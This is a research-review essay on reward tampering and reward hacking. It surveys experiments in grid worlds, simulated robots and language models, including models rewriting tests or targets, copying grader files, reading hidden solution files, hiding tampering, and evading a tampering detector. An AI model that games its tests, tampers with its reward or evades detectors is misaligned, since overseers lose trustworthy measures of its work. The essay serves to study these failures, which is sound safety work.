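Covering the lens takes the least self-knowledge, since the camera is an ordinary object on a stand. To edit its beliefs, the robot has to find them in its own memory and understand how they are stored. Hibbard proposed basing reward on the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. A robot rewarded this way gains nothing from covering the lens, because a black image gives it no reason to believe that the parts have moved. A convincing photograph of a tidy table might still fool it. But editing its beliefs directly takes much more knowledge than covering the lens, so Hibbard's proposal should make tampering harder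 for a bounded planner to find, even if it doesn't remove the incentive.

Majha and colleagues tested four of these routes in AIXIjs, leaving out the two that involve beliefs. They used grid worlds between 7 and 20 squares wide. In each version, a tile like the one in Aslanides's maze made one change, such as replacing the reward signal or making every square look like gold. The agents didn't always find the opportunity to tamper because their computing power was limited, but they tampered consistently when given a long enough horizon.

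This supports the idea that a small planning budget can keep an agent from finding tampering, but it provides little evidence about what the agent must know to tamper. The agents knew the layout of the grid from the start, except for the location of the reward dispenser, and the researchers had represented each kind of tampering as a single tile. An agent could "rewrite its reward function" by walking two squares to the left. Outside a simulation, it would have to find the function and work out what to change.

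### What language models are given

A sorting robot may know nothing about software, but a language model has been trained on a lot of text about tests, reward functions and even AI training. It may also have access to the relevant files. It could therefore need little compute to work out a way of tampering that it has never tried. Experiments on this differ a lot in how much information the researchers gave the model, and their results are hard to interpret without knowing how much it was given.

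In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did a task and then graded their own work. In one condition, the grade was the reward. Exploiting this required no knowledge of the training, since writing a higher number immediately brought a higher reward. After 500 rounds of training on summarising news articles, one model's reward was about 0.95, but its measured accuracy was about 0.05. A version trained on outside grades reached an accuracy of about 0.20.

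Overconfidence, rather than tampering, accounts for more than half of the grade inflation on summaries. In a control condition where the models graded themselves but the grades didn't affect their reward, their grades still exceeded their accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grades were the reward. On judging whether film reviews were positive, where the right answer is clearer, the gap was only about 0.20 even when the grades were the reward. One model also kept an accuracy of 0.75 on simple arithmetic while inflating its grades, so learning to tamper doesn't always stop a model from doing the task.

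The experiment by Denison and colleagues discussed earlier, reported in Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), gave the model knowledge of its training but left it to use that knowledge. The researchers first rewarded the model for flattering users' political views, and later for altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then showed it an editable copy of its own training code, told it that it was in training, and gave it a private place to write out its reasoning. It tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and tried to hide the tampering in seven of them.

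A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials, so its true rate is very unlikely to be above 0.003%. The difference came from what the earlier tasks had rewarded, and access to the code was not enough on its own. Later training the model that did tamper not to flatter users made tampering much rarer but didn't eliminate it. Anthropic said at the time that a model has to know it is in training even to consider tampering, and that the models then in everyday use probably had little such awareness unless someone told them.

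Later experiments varied the source of the knowledge. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models on programming tasks with weak tests and told them about the weaknesses, either through hints in the prompt or through synthetic documents from an earlier stage of training. They wanted to study what else changes in a model that learns to cheat, so it made sense to help the models learn to cheat.

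*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) compares the two sources of knowledge in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models could interfere with the program that runs the tests in three ways, all of which count as tampering. When the prompt described these methods, all four models learned to pass the tests by using them and hardly ever solved the problems. Telling the models not to interfere delayed and reduced the tampering but didn't prevent it.

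In the other version, the prompt for reward training didn't mention tampering. Instead, the models had read about 49,000 synthetic documents that described the three methods and called them misaligned. This step used a recipe adapted from *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), an open replication of MacDiarmid and colleagues' work. All four models still learned to tamper.

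As a control, two of the models also went through reward training without having read the documents, and they rarely passed even the weak tests. They didn't pass often after reading the documents without reward training either. Hu and colleagues therefore needed both to produce a model that tampered regularly. This is good evidence that missing knowledge can prevent tampering, at least for small models on problems they mostly can't solve. It also suggests that pretraining may not supply the knowledge in a usable form. Before any reward training, another of the small models could tell in a multiple-choice quiz that the three methods were ways of cheating, but recognising a trick in a quiz is much easier than thinking of it in the middle of a programming problem.

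Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, gave a 70-billion-parameter model both kinds of help. Every run had hints in the prompt, and some runs used a model that had also been trained on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable. With the documents, the model learned to cheat faster and more reliably, and nearly every run was cheating after 10 to 15 of the 24 training steps. Jose and Stastny credit both the facts in the documents and their approving tone. The disapproving documents in the other study also led to tampering, so approval can't be essential. We can't tell from either result whether exploits are easier to find than honest solutions. Jose and Stastny had deliberately made the tests wrong, so correct code couldn't pass them.

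A model can also learn a tampering trick from another model's work, without any experience of its own. Hu and colleagues showed 14 models solutions to other problems, written by a model that had learned to tamper, and said that each had passed the tests. They also told the models that the test program would automatically load any extra files they created, which is useful for interfering with it. With five such examples from one of the tampering models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each tampered in about 73% of their own solutions. GPT-5.5 and most of the smaller models hardly ever did. Hu and colleagues note that a low rate can mean that a model couldn't recognise or reproduce the trick, or that its safety training made it unwilling to. Unwillingness seems more likely for GPT-5.5, because it is a strong programmer.

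EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* comes closest to testing whether models can work out an untried mechanism. The researchers trained two models on examples of some kinds of exploit, then tested them on 13 kinds not in the examples. When the prompt told the models to look for exploits but left them to work out the details, both found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, one model still exploited about 25% of the cases, but the other exploited fewer than 5%. The second model could evidently work out many more exploits than it used, so it lacked a reason to look.

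## What trial and error meets first

A model-free learner adjusts its behaviour from past rewards instead of simulating futures, so it has no planning budget. Reward can only reinforce behaviour that has occurred, so the learner is limited by *exploration*, the range of behaviour it happens to produce, rather than by planning depth or breadth.

Suppose the sorting robot is a learner of this kind and starts by choosing among its four commands at random. In each episode, its first five commands have a 1 in 1,024 chance of draping the rag over the lens. If sorting brings no reward until all twelve commands are right, the robot will complete the job by chance only about once in 16.8 million episodes, so it will almost certainly cover the lens first.

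With graded reward, whether the robot discovers the rag depends on how fast it learns to sort. If it behaves randomly for 200 episodes before it sorts well, it has an 18% chance of draping the rag at least once in that time. Suppose that afterwards it gives each correct sorting command a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest evenly among the other three commands. If all five rag commands are among the unlikely ones, its chance of draping the rag falls to about 1 in 24 million per episode. Learning the task then makes accidental tampering much rarer, and the size of the reward from tampering doesn't affect the robot's behavior until it has received that reward.

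### Why a learner might not seek reward

Turner (2022) makes a more general argument of this kind in *Reward is not the optimization target*. In one example, a person presses a button to reward an agent for putting rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations that led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. It doesn't automatically create thoughts about reward. The agent may later learn that the button delivers reward, and predict that pressing the button would make it do so more often. But nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that. Turner concludes that such agents probably won't pursue reward for its own sake, unless thoughts about reward were already guiding their actions when the reward arrived.

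Some theorems seem to contradict this, since they guarantee that a learner will eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner replies that the theorems' conditions don't hold in the real world. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so practical agents explore less and may never try tampering.

This reply is more convincing for elaborate tampering than for the rag, which is harmless to try and takes only five commands. Turner accepts that an agent that hits the reward button while exploring will become more likely to hit it again, and suggests keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict what pressing it would do. The argument therefore offers little protection when tampering is easy and already within the agent's reach.

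Turner's argument is also about what agents want, which their behaviour may not reveal. A language model that writes the expected answers into its code is gaming its tests, but that doesn't show that it cares about reward for its own sake. An agent with no interest in reward can also tamper out of habit. Turner's essay covers model-free methods and mostly leaves out language models. These have already been trained on text about rewards when reward training begins, so they can already produce thoughts about reward, which the training can then reinforce.

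A related argument covers agents that do plan, but judge outcomes by values they have learned from past rewards. The usual comparison is with an addictive drug. A person can understand exactly how the drug works and still refuse it, because they judge the plan by their present values, which the drug would change only after they took it. Similarly, an agent that has learned to value sorted parts could foresee that a rag would bring more reward and still reject the plan. If it ever tried the rag, its values would change and it would probably use the rag again. The danger for such an agent is carrying out a tampering plan by accident, since merely finding one in its search is harmless. The bounded planner defined earlier lacks this protection because it ranks plans by the reward it predicts.

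Critics object that an agent with such values may have learned to value the wrong thing. An agent that values sorted parts might value a picture of sorted parts just as much, or might come to value the score itself. Defenders answer that continued learning would correct the first mistake, because looking at a picture brings no reward. That answer fails if the picture is in front of the robot's camera, because the picture then does bring reward.

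### A planner inside the network

The main objection is that training without planning can produce a network that plans, just as evolution, which does no planning, produced people who plan. Suppose training rewards a network for pulling the better of two levers, and the engineers keep swapping which lever is better. A network with no memory learns to pull one lever and keeps pulling it after a swap until further training corrects it. A network that receives its recent choices and rewards as input can learn to switch levers after a few failures in a row, and it can keep doing this after the engineers stop training it. The learning algorithm has no model of the levers, but it has produced a network that keeps track of where the reward is.

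A planner that formed inside a network could evaluate a way of tampering that the network had never tried. The limits on depth, breadth and knowledge from the earlier sections would then apply to that planner. But it might not track reward. The network with the levers has to track reward, because the better lever keeps changing and reward is the only sign of which one it is. A robot that has sorted similar parts for years can do just as well by tracking the parts instead. Training on many different tasks, each with its own source of reward, therefore seems more likely to produce a planner that seeks reward than long training on one task.

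### One press to satisfy every need

In Metoyer's grid world, described in the first section, an agent has 640 steps to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. On 200 sampled layouts, the shortest solution took between 9 and 26 steps, with a median of 17. The agent gets a reward of almost 1 for reaching the goal quickly, and 0.1 for reaching it just before the steps run out.

The agent also has three needs, which it relieves by seeing new views, grasping objects and opening doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step. The *drive*, D, is the sum of their squares, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step, the agent receives extra reward equal to the fall in D, or loses reward if D rises. One of its seven actions sets all three needs to zero. This counts as tampering because it changes the inputs to the reward calculation without the agent seeing, grasping or opening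 anything.

The extra reward has a strict limit. Over an episode of T steps, it adds up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T.

The intermediate drives cancel out. Since D_T can't be negative, the total is at most D₀, or 0.75, and discounting later rewards doesn't raise that limit. The first press can earn the full 0.75 immediately, but later presses only recover reward the agent lost as its needs grew.

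An episode that never reaches the goal brings no other reward, so it can't earn more than 0.75. On every sampled layout, Metoyer found a route to the goal that included one or two presses and earned at least 1.46. In a simplified version of the task, the presses added only 0.012 or 0.048 to what an agent could earn without them, depending on how fast the needs grew.

Even so, agents with the reset action solved the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, as noted in the first section. Nine of the 80 runs without it also failed, all in one of the four settings. Those runs failed because the agents gamed the reward, rather than tampering with it, by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up to relieve the need to grasp. In a second task, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball, which took at least 14 or 15 steps. Agents solved it in all 20 runs without the reset action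 and in none of the 20 runs with it.

Having needs did not by itself make the agents fail. In one setting of the first task, agents without needs succeeded in 11 of 20 runs, while agents with needs but no reset succeeded in all 20. Agents with both needs and a reset succeeded in one.

The agents found the short exploit first, since an agent acting at random presses reset about once every seven steps. But they also reached the goal at least once in 79 of the 80 runs with the reset, and the median run first reached it after 27,344 of its 2 million steps. Reaching the goal occasionally didn't teach the agents to do it again. Of the 77 runs that found the goal and ended in failure, only 7 had partly learned the task before losing it.

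The agents didn't learn to tamper very precisely either. Their choices stayed close to random throughout training. They pressed reset on 6% to 27% of steps, depending on the setting, compared with 14% for a fully random agent. When the needs grew slowly, they pressed it less often than the random agent.

Metoyer suggests an explanation but didn't test it. An agent acting almost at random presses reset so often that its needs stay low, so it collects nearly all of the 0.75 without learning anything. The frequent small rewards from pressing may then keep it from learning from the rare reward for reaching the goal. The trained agents collected between 93% and 96% of the limit. If the explanation is right, the agents ended up with the exploit instead of a task with about twice the reward because the exploit was available from the start and took almost no learning. All the runs used one learning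 algorithm, PPO, with one setting for how strongly training encouraged random behaviour, and a different setting might have given a different result.

### Putting a price on tampering

Metoyer also charged agents for each press, in the setting where needs grew slowly.

| Cost per press | Runs that solved the task | Steps spent pressing reset (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
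| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |
| No reset action | 20 of 20 | – |

The success at a cost of 0.1 was a surprise, because Metoyer had predicted that only about 3 of the 20 runs would solve the task. In the simplified version, an ideal agent stops pressing once the cost exceeds about 0.011, so 0.01 is just below the threshold and 0.1 is far above it.

The threshold doesn't fully explain why a learner failed at a penalty of 0.01, because an ideal agent would solve the task at any of these penalties. The total penalty for careless pressing probably matters too. At 0.01 per press, agents pressed about 27 times per episode and lost 0.27, which still left them with much of the 0.75. At 0.1, the same number of presses would lose them 2.7 and leave them worse off than if they had never pressed. Penalising tampering did slow learning somewhat. Averaged over all of training, agents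 succeeded in about 60% of episodes at a penalty of 0.1, compared with 90% when there was no reset.

### Rocks, diamonds and a hidden button

An agent that has already learned the task can still switch to tampering. Everitt and colleagues use a running example in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. At each step, its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, ran a version with a switch that changes the reward for each rock from −1 to +10.

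The agents first trained in a copy of the grid without the switch, so they couldn't have learned the exploit before the task. When the switch was added, an ordinary learner still took up the exploit. Random exploration soon finds exploits in grids this small, and the learner favored this one because a rock now gave ten times as much reward as a diamond.

Opryshko and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that has to move its tip to a target. The arm loses reward for distance from the target and for effort, so its normal reward is never above zero. They added a bonus of 50 for keeping the tip inside a small, fixed region for 15 steps in a row, as though the arm were holding down a hidden reward button. Random movements are very unlikely to earn this bonus, but the ordinary learner consistently discovered it, typically when the target happened to lie inside the region and doing the task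 kept the tip there.

In this case, learning the task made tampering easier to discover, whereas learning to sort made the robot less likely to use the rag. The difference is whether doing the task brings the agent into contact with the means of tampering. More generally, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, expect accidental tampering to be hard to avoid if the reward channel is made of things the agent has to handle to do its job.

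Opryshko and colleagues propose a method based on the idea that an agent's present values could protect it from tampering. When a reward differs from what the agent expected, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without it. It then uses the agent's current estimates of reward to compare how well the two copies would behave. If the copy trained with the new experience scores lower, the method discards that experience.

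Across seven tasks, agents with this check did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, although one task also needed a world model that stayed accurate when an observation was corrupted. The check works only if the agent has already learned suitable values. In one grid world, 300 steps of training without the exploit were enough, but without that training the agent did no better than an ordinary learner. So learned values can protect an agent even after it has tried tampering, if something stops the first rewards it gets from tampering from changing those values.

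### Rewards stored in movable blocks

REALab is a simulated three-dimensional world in which the distance between two blocks stores the agent's reward. The agent is supposed to collect apples, but it can also pick up or throw the blocks. In one task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, trained a standard agent on this task. It tampered in 78% of episodes and collected apples worth 1.0 on average, compared with 14.8 for an agent whose reward didn't pass through the blocks. According to Kumar and colleagues, the standard agent walks straight to the blocks and carries them off, because moving them changes the reward far more than any apple does. Tampering gave more reward, but the measurements come from the end of training,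 so they don't show whether the agent learned to collect apples first.

The agent with the secure reward disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, even though it had nothing to gain from doing so. A learner that disturbed them at the same rate would have about a 95% chance of tampering at least once in its first 50 episodes, so discovering the exploit can't have been very difficult here.

Uesato and colleagues left the exploit easy to discover but changed which actions get the credit for it. They began with agents that, as in MONA, maximise only an approval score for the current action. With two different learning algorithms, these agents tampered in 18% and 26% of episodes, mostly when collecting apples took them close to a block. In the next version, *decoupled approval*, the agent chooses two actions independently, carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other. Suppose it throws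 a block, which adds 100 to the stored score. The extra 100 is credited to the action it asked about, which is no more likely than usual to be throwing because it was chosen independently. Over many attempts, the extra reward favours no action over any other.

With decoupled approval, tampering fell to 6% and 12%, and the agents collected more apples. The proof that decoupled approval removes the incentive to tamper assumes that tampering raises every score by the same amount. That assumption would fail if the agent persuaded a supervisor to like one particular action.

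They also trained a network to detect tampering, subtracted a penalty from the reward based on the detector's estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode if that probability exceeded one half. The detector had worked well on a separate standard agent. The agent trained with this penalty took longer to start tampering, but eventually tampered in 84% of episodes. It learned to move each block a little at a time, which often escaped detection. This agent could vary how it tampered until it found a way that the detector missed, whereas Metoyer's grid world had only one tampering action, and every press carried the same penalty.

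### When cheating pays the same as solving

Tampering earned more reward than the task in the rocks-and-diamonds world and REALab. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives language models a puzzle in which a successful exploit earns the same reward as an honest solution. The model has to combine numbers such as 6, 83, 96 and 10, using each one once, to reach a target such as 57. It receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both. It gets a reward of 1 if the test passes, plus a small reward for correct formatting. It can make the test pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target, or rewriting the test so that anything passes. Cheating still earns more reward on average, because it also works on puzzles that the model can't solve.

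Of eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, only two learned to cheat when the researchers put them straight into reward training. The other six got better at the puzzles. One of the two that cheated failed to reach the target of 57, calculated that 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 makes 175, and changed the target to 175. In both models, cheating began as the share of puzzles they solved honestly stopped rising. Trial and error therefore found honest solutions first, and seems to have led to the exploit when honest progress ran out.

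The timing alone doesn't prove that, because a model would also stop improving if it started to cheat on puzzles it would soon have learned to solve. But the training method makes the first explanation plausible. It takes eight attempts at each puzzle and reinforces those that score above the average for that puzzle. A cheating attempt is therefore reinforced strongly if the other seven all fail, but not at all if they are all correct. So the pressure to cheat comes from puzzles that the model usually gets wrong.

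Khalifa and colleagues next trained models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, then gave the models the same reward training as before. About 1.2% of the solutions cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which hadn't cheated before, now reached cheating rates of 80% to 90% during training, and they solved fewer puzzles honestly as they cheated more. Llama 3.1 8B still hardly ever cheated.

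When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero and the model eventually solved about 78% of the puzzles. With the examples included, it cheated on 96% of them in the final evaluation. The reward for cheating was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. This is strong evidence that a highly rewarded exploit can go unused because a learner seldom or never tries it. In three smaller models, each trained on 2,000 examples, cheating generally began earlier when 10% or 20% of the examples contained cheating than when 5% did.

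A penalty worked better here than in REALab. The researchers subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward whenever Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated. All three penalties brought cheating below 20%, with larger penalties reducing it more, and the model continued to get better at solving puzzles. Even with the smallest penalty, cheating on an impossible puzzle still earned a reward of 0.75, while failing earned nothing, so an ideal reward maximiser would have kept cheating on those puzzles. But on puzzles that some attempts solved, an honest solution now scored higher than a cheating one, so training favoured honest solutions. The model also couldn't cheat undetected, because every exploit changed one of the files, and a simple comparison with the originals would reveal the change.

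## Exploits and honest solutions under limited reasoning in language models

A language model that reasons before it answers writes its reasoning in *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and a model working as an agent also makes *tool calls*, such as running a command or opening a file. Both take time and money, so developers limit them. If exploits are the shorter plans, a model should need less reasoning to earn reward from an exploit than from an honest solution. It should also exploit more often when honest work takes more tool calls, and less often when the exploit takes more. Experiments since late 2025 support all three predictions to some degree, but mostly with exploits that researchers had planted or left easily accessible.

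### Reward from unfinished reasoning

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, measured how early in its reasoning a model can already earn its reward. Their method, TRACE, works like this:

1. The model reasons about a problem and answers it.
2. The researchers cut the reasoning short at several points and make the model answer immediately at each one.
3. They calculate the average reward at each cut. For maths, they sample five answers and take the share that earn the reward. For programming, they take one answer and usually use the share of tests it passes.
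4. They plot this reward against the percentage of the reasoning that the model had to work with, and measure the area under the curve.

Suppose one model averages a reward of 0.9 with none of its reasoning and 1 with a quarter or more of it, so the area under its reward curve is about 0.99. Another averages 0.1 with none or a quarter of its reasoning, 0.2 with half, 0.5 with three-quarters and 1 with all of it, for an area of about 0.34. A large area means that most of the written reasoning wasn't needed to earn the reward.

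Wang and colleagues planted four loopholes and trained models on each:

| Task | Leaked answer | Faulty checker |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | The right answer stands before the question, like a problem number | Any negative number passes |
| Programming | The prompt contains a correct solution and tells the model not to use it | Any program containing the word "else" passes |

The models were small and open, including versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers tested whether a model relied on a leaked answer by replacing it with a wrong one and checking whether the model then failed.

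A 3-billion-parameter model trained with leaked maths answers could earn the reward almost from the start of its reasoning, while a model trained on the same problems without the leak earned it only towards the end. The length of the written reasoning didn't distinguish the two. In one response, the exploiting model worked out that a horse on a chessboard would earn a net 2 carrots, then found a flimsy reason to change its answer to 0, the number in the prompt.

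TRACE flags a response if its area is larger than the model's average before reward training. Wang and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged responses that are exploits with the share of exploits that the method catches, and have a maximum of 1. With leaked maths answers, TRACE scored close to 1, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning and looked for signs of cheating. With leaked programming solutions, TRACE scored 0.6, compared with below 0.1 for a 32-billion-parameter model doing the same check.

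TRACE did worse in a later test. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the TRACE paper, tested the method on models that were still learning to use the same kinds of leak. TRACE scored about 0.6 on programming and no more than 0.53 on maths early in training. An early reward therefore seems to be a better sign of a well-practised exploit than of a new one.

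These results concern how much reasoning a model needs to use an exploit it has already learned in training. They are much weaker evidence about how much it needs to find one. Wang and colleagues came closer to testing this by disguising the leaked maths answer as a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. With the plain answer, a 7-billion-parameter model learned the exploit within a few training steps. Each extra stage of calculation slowed the learning, but the model still learned the exploit in every version and ended with a reward close to 1, presumably because a little arithmetic was still much easier than the original problem. The extra calculation also made the exploit more visible, since the model had to write the arithmetic down.

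A model can settle on an answer early without using an exploit. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model's forced immediate answers matched its answers after full reasoning on 67% of forecasting questions, with no loophole involved. Forcing answers can also make honest reasoning look slower than it is. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) reports that models often reach a point where they would get the right answer if allowed to continue freely, but on nearly half of those problems they fail if forced to answer immediately. The real difference in effort between exploiting and solving may therefore be smaller than it appears in the TRACE curves.

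The area also depends on the share of the reasoning, not on the number of tokens, so a developer can't use it to work out how small a token budget would have to be to leave a model enough tokens only for the exploit.

### Making honest work longer

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) directly varies how hard it is to do a task honestly. The benchmark gives an agent a command line, a Python interpreter and 15 minutes to do a task such as cleaning data, searching server logs, speeding up a program or rebuilding a damaged data set. A grading program outside the agent's workspace recomputes the correct result, and a set of rules is used to search the agent's activity log for exploits. Each task has a standard version and a hard version with two to ten times as much data, stricter formats and more hidden checks. The hard version is meant to offer the same exploits as the standard one.

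The median successful honest run took 12 tool calls on standard tasks and 23 on hard ones. The table gives the share of runs with an exploit for seven of the 13 models.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
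| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose in all 13 models. If difficulty made no difference and each rate was as likely to fall as to rise, all 13 would rise about once in 8,000 tries. The models faced the same kinds of task, so they aren't 13 fully independent tests, but the direction is fairly convincing. For a single model with a rate near zero, the increase amounts to a few runs, and Thaman doesn't count it as significant.

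It is less clear that extra honest work caused the rise, because the hard versions also tighten the limits on time and memory. They also contain more decoy files, which Thaman lists among the material that can give an agent improper help, so there may have been slightly more exploits to find as well as more work to do.

The size of the effect also counts against a simple version of the short-plan view. A planner that tried plans in order of length would exploit nearly every task that had a shorter exploit. Even on hard tasks, the most exploit-prone model used exploits in fewer than a quarter of its runs, and the Claude 4.5 models used them in fewer than one in fifty. These models behave more like the guided search described earlier, in which training makes some plans far more likely to be considered than others.

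In one log-searching task, an agent has to extract the labels of certain requests from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 used only two calls to list the contents of the task folder, find an index that belonged to the grader, and copy the labels from it. o3 was also able to solve the task honestly, and did so when it couldn't access the index. The exploit required hardly any extra search, because an honest agent might well start by listing the folder too.

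### Chains of tasks

Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps, where each step needs the output of the one before. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps and somewhat more common in chains of three or four. The exploit rate rose sharply at five steps, then levelled off or fell slightly.

Thaman attributes the jump to a change in what the agent can check. In the first four steps, it can test its own output, for example by counting records or comparing formats. The fifth step is the first one the grader checks against hidden data. An agent that can't confirm its honest work has less reason to expect a reward for it, which makes a shortcut relatively more attractive.

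Extra steps also give an agent extra chances to exploit something, but that alone would produce a different pattern. The average exploit rate at five steps was 8.1%. If every step carried the same risk, the rate would climb smoothly and reach about 11% at seven steps, with no jump at five. The pattern fits Thaman's explanation better, but the evidence is thin. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, which makes 65 chains per length across all the models, so 8.1% is about five chains. A more direct test would run the fifth step on its own and compare it with earlier steps run on their own. (SpecBench, another benchmark from 2026, looks at much longer programming tasks.)

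### Training models to reason

In Thaman's results, exploit rates differ much more between models than between standard and hard tasks. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same design and initial training on text, but developers then trained V3 mainly to imitate example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 exploited 0.6% of tasks and R1-Zero 13.9%, with a similar gap in all four kinds of task. OpenAI's models follow the same pattern. GPT-4o exploited 0.9% of tasks, and four models trained to reason at length exploited between 6.8% and 11.8%.

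The models that do the most reasoning exploited the most. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised exploit rates, and that the rates rose when models put more effort into reasoning. These results are some evidence against the idea that models exploit because they can't reason for long enough, since more reasoning can help a model find an exploit as well as a solution.

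But besides changing the amount of reasoning, reinforcement learning may have rewarded exploits, which would make a model more likely to think of them and more willing to use them. The 2026 paper couldn't separate this effect from that of a general habit of reasoning, because outside researchers can't see how companies trained their models. The DeepSeek comparison has the same weakness, since the two models' later training differed in several ways.

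Thaman tested models from 2024 and 2025, which their successors have since surpassed, so the exact rates are weak evidence about models in use at the end of 2026. The difference between standard and hard tasks is more likely to hold in newer models, because it appeared in models with very different rates.

### Harder games

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) varied the difficulty of both the task and the exploit. It gave language models text versions of familiar games and a simulated file system. A file somewhere in that system contained the solution, and the game's source code, also stored there, had a deliberate bug. A program recorded each time a model opened the solution file or used the bug, so nobody had to judge afterwards whether an exploit had occurred.

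To vary the difficulty of the task, the researchers used three games with five levels each.

| Game | Easiest level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| Wordle (guess a hidden five-letter word) | 6 guesses | 2 guesses |
| Tower of Hanoi | 3 disks | 7 disks |
| Fifteen Puzzle | 5 random moves from the solution | 50 random moves from the solution |

They tested Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.6 Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 Codex. Each model made ten attempts at each level of each game, for 750 attempts in all. In most combinations of model and game, exploits became steadily more common as the game got harder. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of any one rate (three exploits in ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%), so the evidence is that the same trend appears in most combinations.

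In Tower of Hanoi, raising the difficulty lengthens the honest solution much more than the exploit. With n disks, the shortest honest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. The bug lets the player put a larger disk on a smaller one, so the player can move all the disks except the largest to the spare peg one by one, move the largest to its destination, and then move the others on top of it. This takes 2n − 1 moves. The exploit therefore takes 5 moves instead of 7 at the easiest level, which has three disks, and 13 instead of 127 at the hardest, which has seven.

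In Wordle, by contrast, even a perfect player with two guesses will usually fail, because one round of feedback seldom identifies the word. More computation can't supply the missing information. The hardest level therefore tests whether a model will exploit the game when it has almost no chance of winning honestly, but it provides little evidence about which plan a limited search would find first.

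In both games, the exploit had an advantage from the start because a model could search the whole file system without using up any guesses or moves. In one attempt at Wordle with two guesses, a model read the source code before guessing. It noticed that the game fills out a short guess with letters from the secret word, and planned to use this to reveal the answer.

### Better-hidden answers

To vary the difficulty of the exploit, Roth and colleagues kept to Wordle and hid the solution file at six levels, with 30 attempts per model at each:

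- At level 0, the prompt told the model where the file was.
- At level 1, the file was in the model's home folder among other files, and a single command would list it.
- At levels 2 and 3, it was one or two folders further down.
- At level 4, there were many more irrelevant files and folders.
- At level 5, the researchers had also encrypted the file and put the key in a separate folder.

Exploits became less common at each successive level for the Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 opened the file every time at level 0 and never at any higher level.

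The result for Qwen and Kimi comes unusually close to separating finding an exploit from preferring it. Both models were willing to use the answer once they knew where it was. At level 1, finding it took one command that didn't count against their budget, so they can't have run out of budget and evidently didn't look. An exploit can be very short and still go unused if nothing prompts the model to consider it. The comparison isn't perfect, because a model might take being told where a solution file is as permission to open it.

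Experience can make up for the lack of a prompt. In another experiment, the Claude, GPT and Gemini models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. They often found the solution file only after several games, but a model that had used the file once almost always used it again. A long search for an exploit can therefore be worthwhile if the agent expects to reuse what it finds.

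How often models use exploits also depends on their willingness to do so. All five models used exploits less often when the prompt explicitly forbade them than when it only gave the rules of the game, though none stopped completely. The instruction didn't move any files or change the number of steps, so the drop can't be explained by exploits being harder to find.

### How much of this is tampering?

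Most of these exploits don't alter the reward channel. A model that copies a leaked answer or adds a minus sign to satisfy a faulty checker hasn't changed how its work is measured. In Thaman's benchmark, the most common exploit was skipping or fabricating a step, at 31% of all exploits. Leaked information accounted for 24%, and tampering for 19%. Agents exploited about 6.5% of tasks, so they tampered in about 1% of all tasks.

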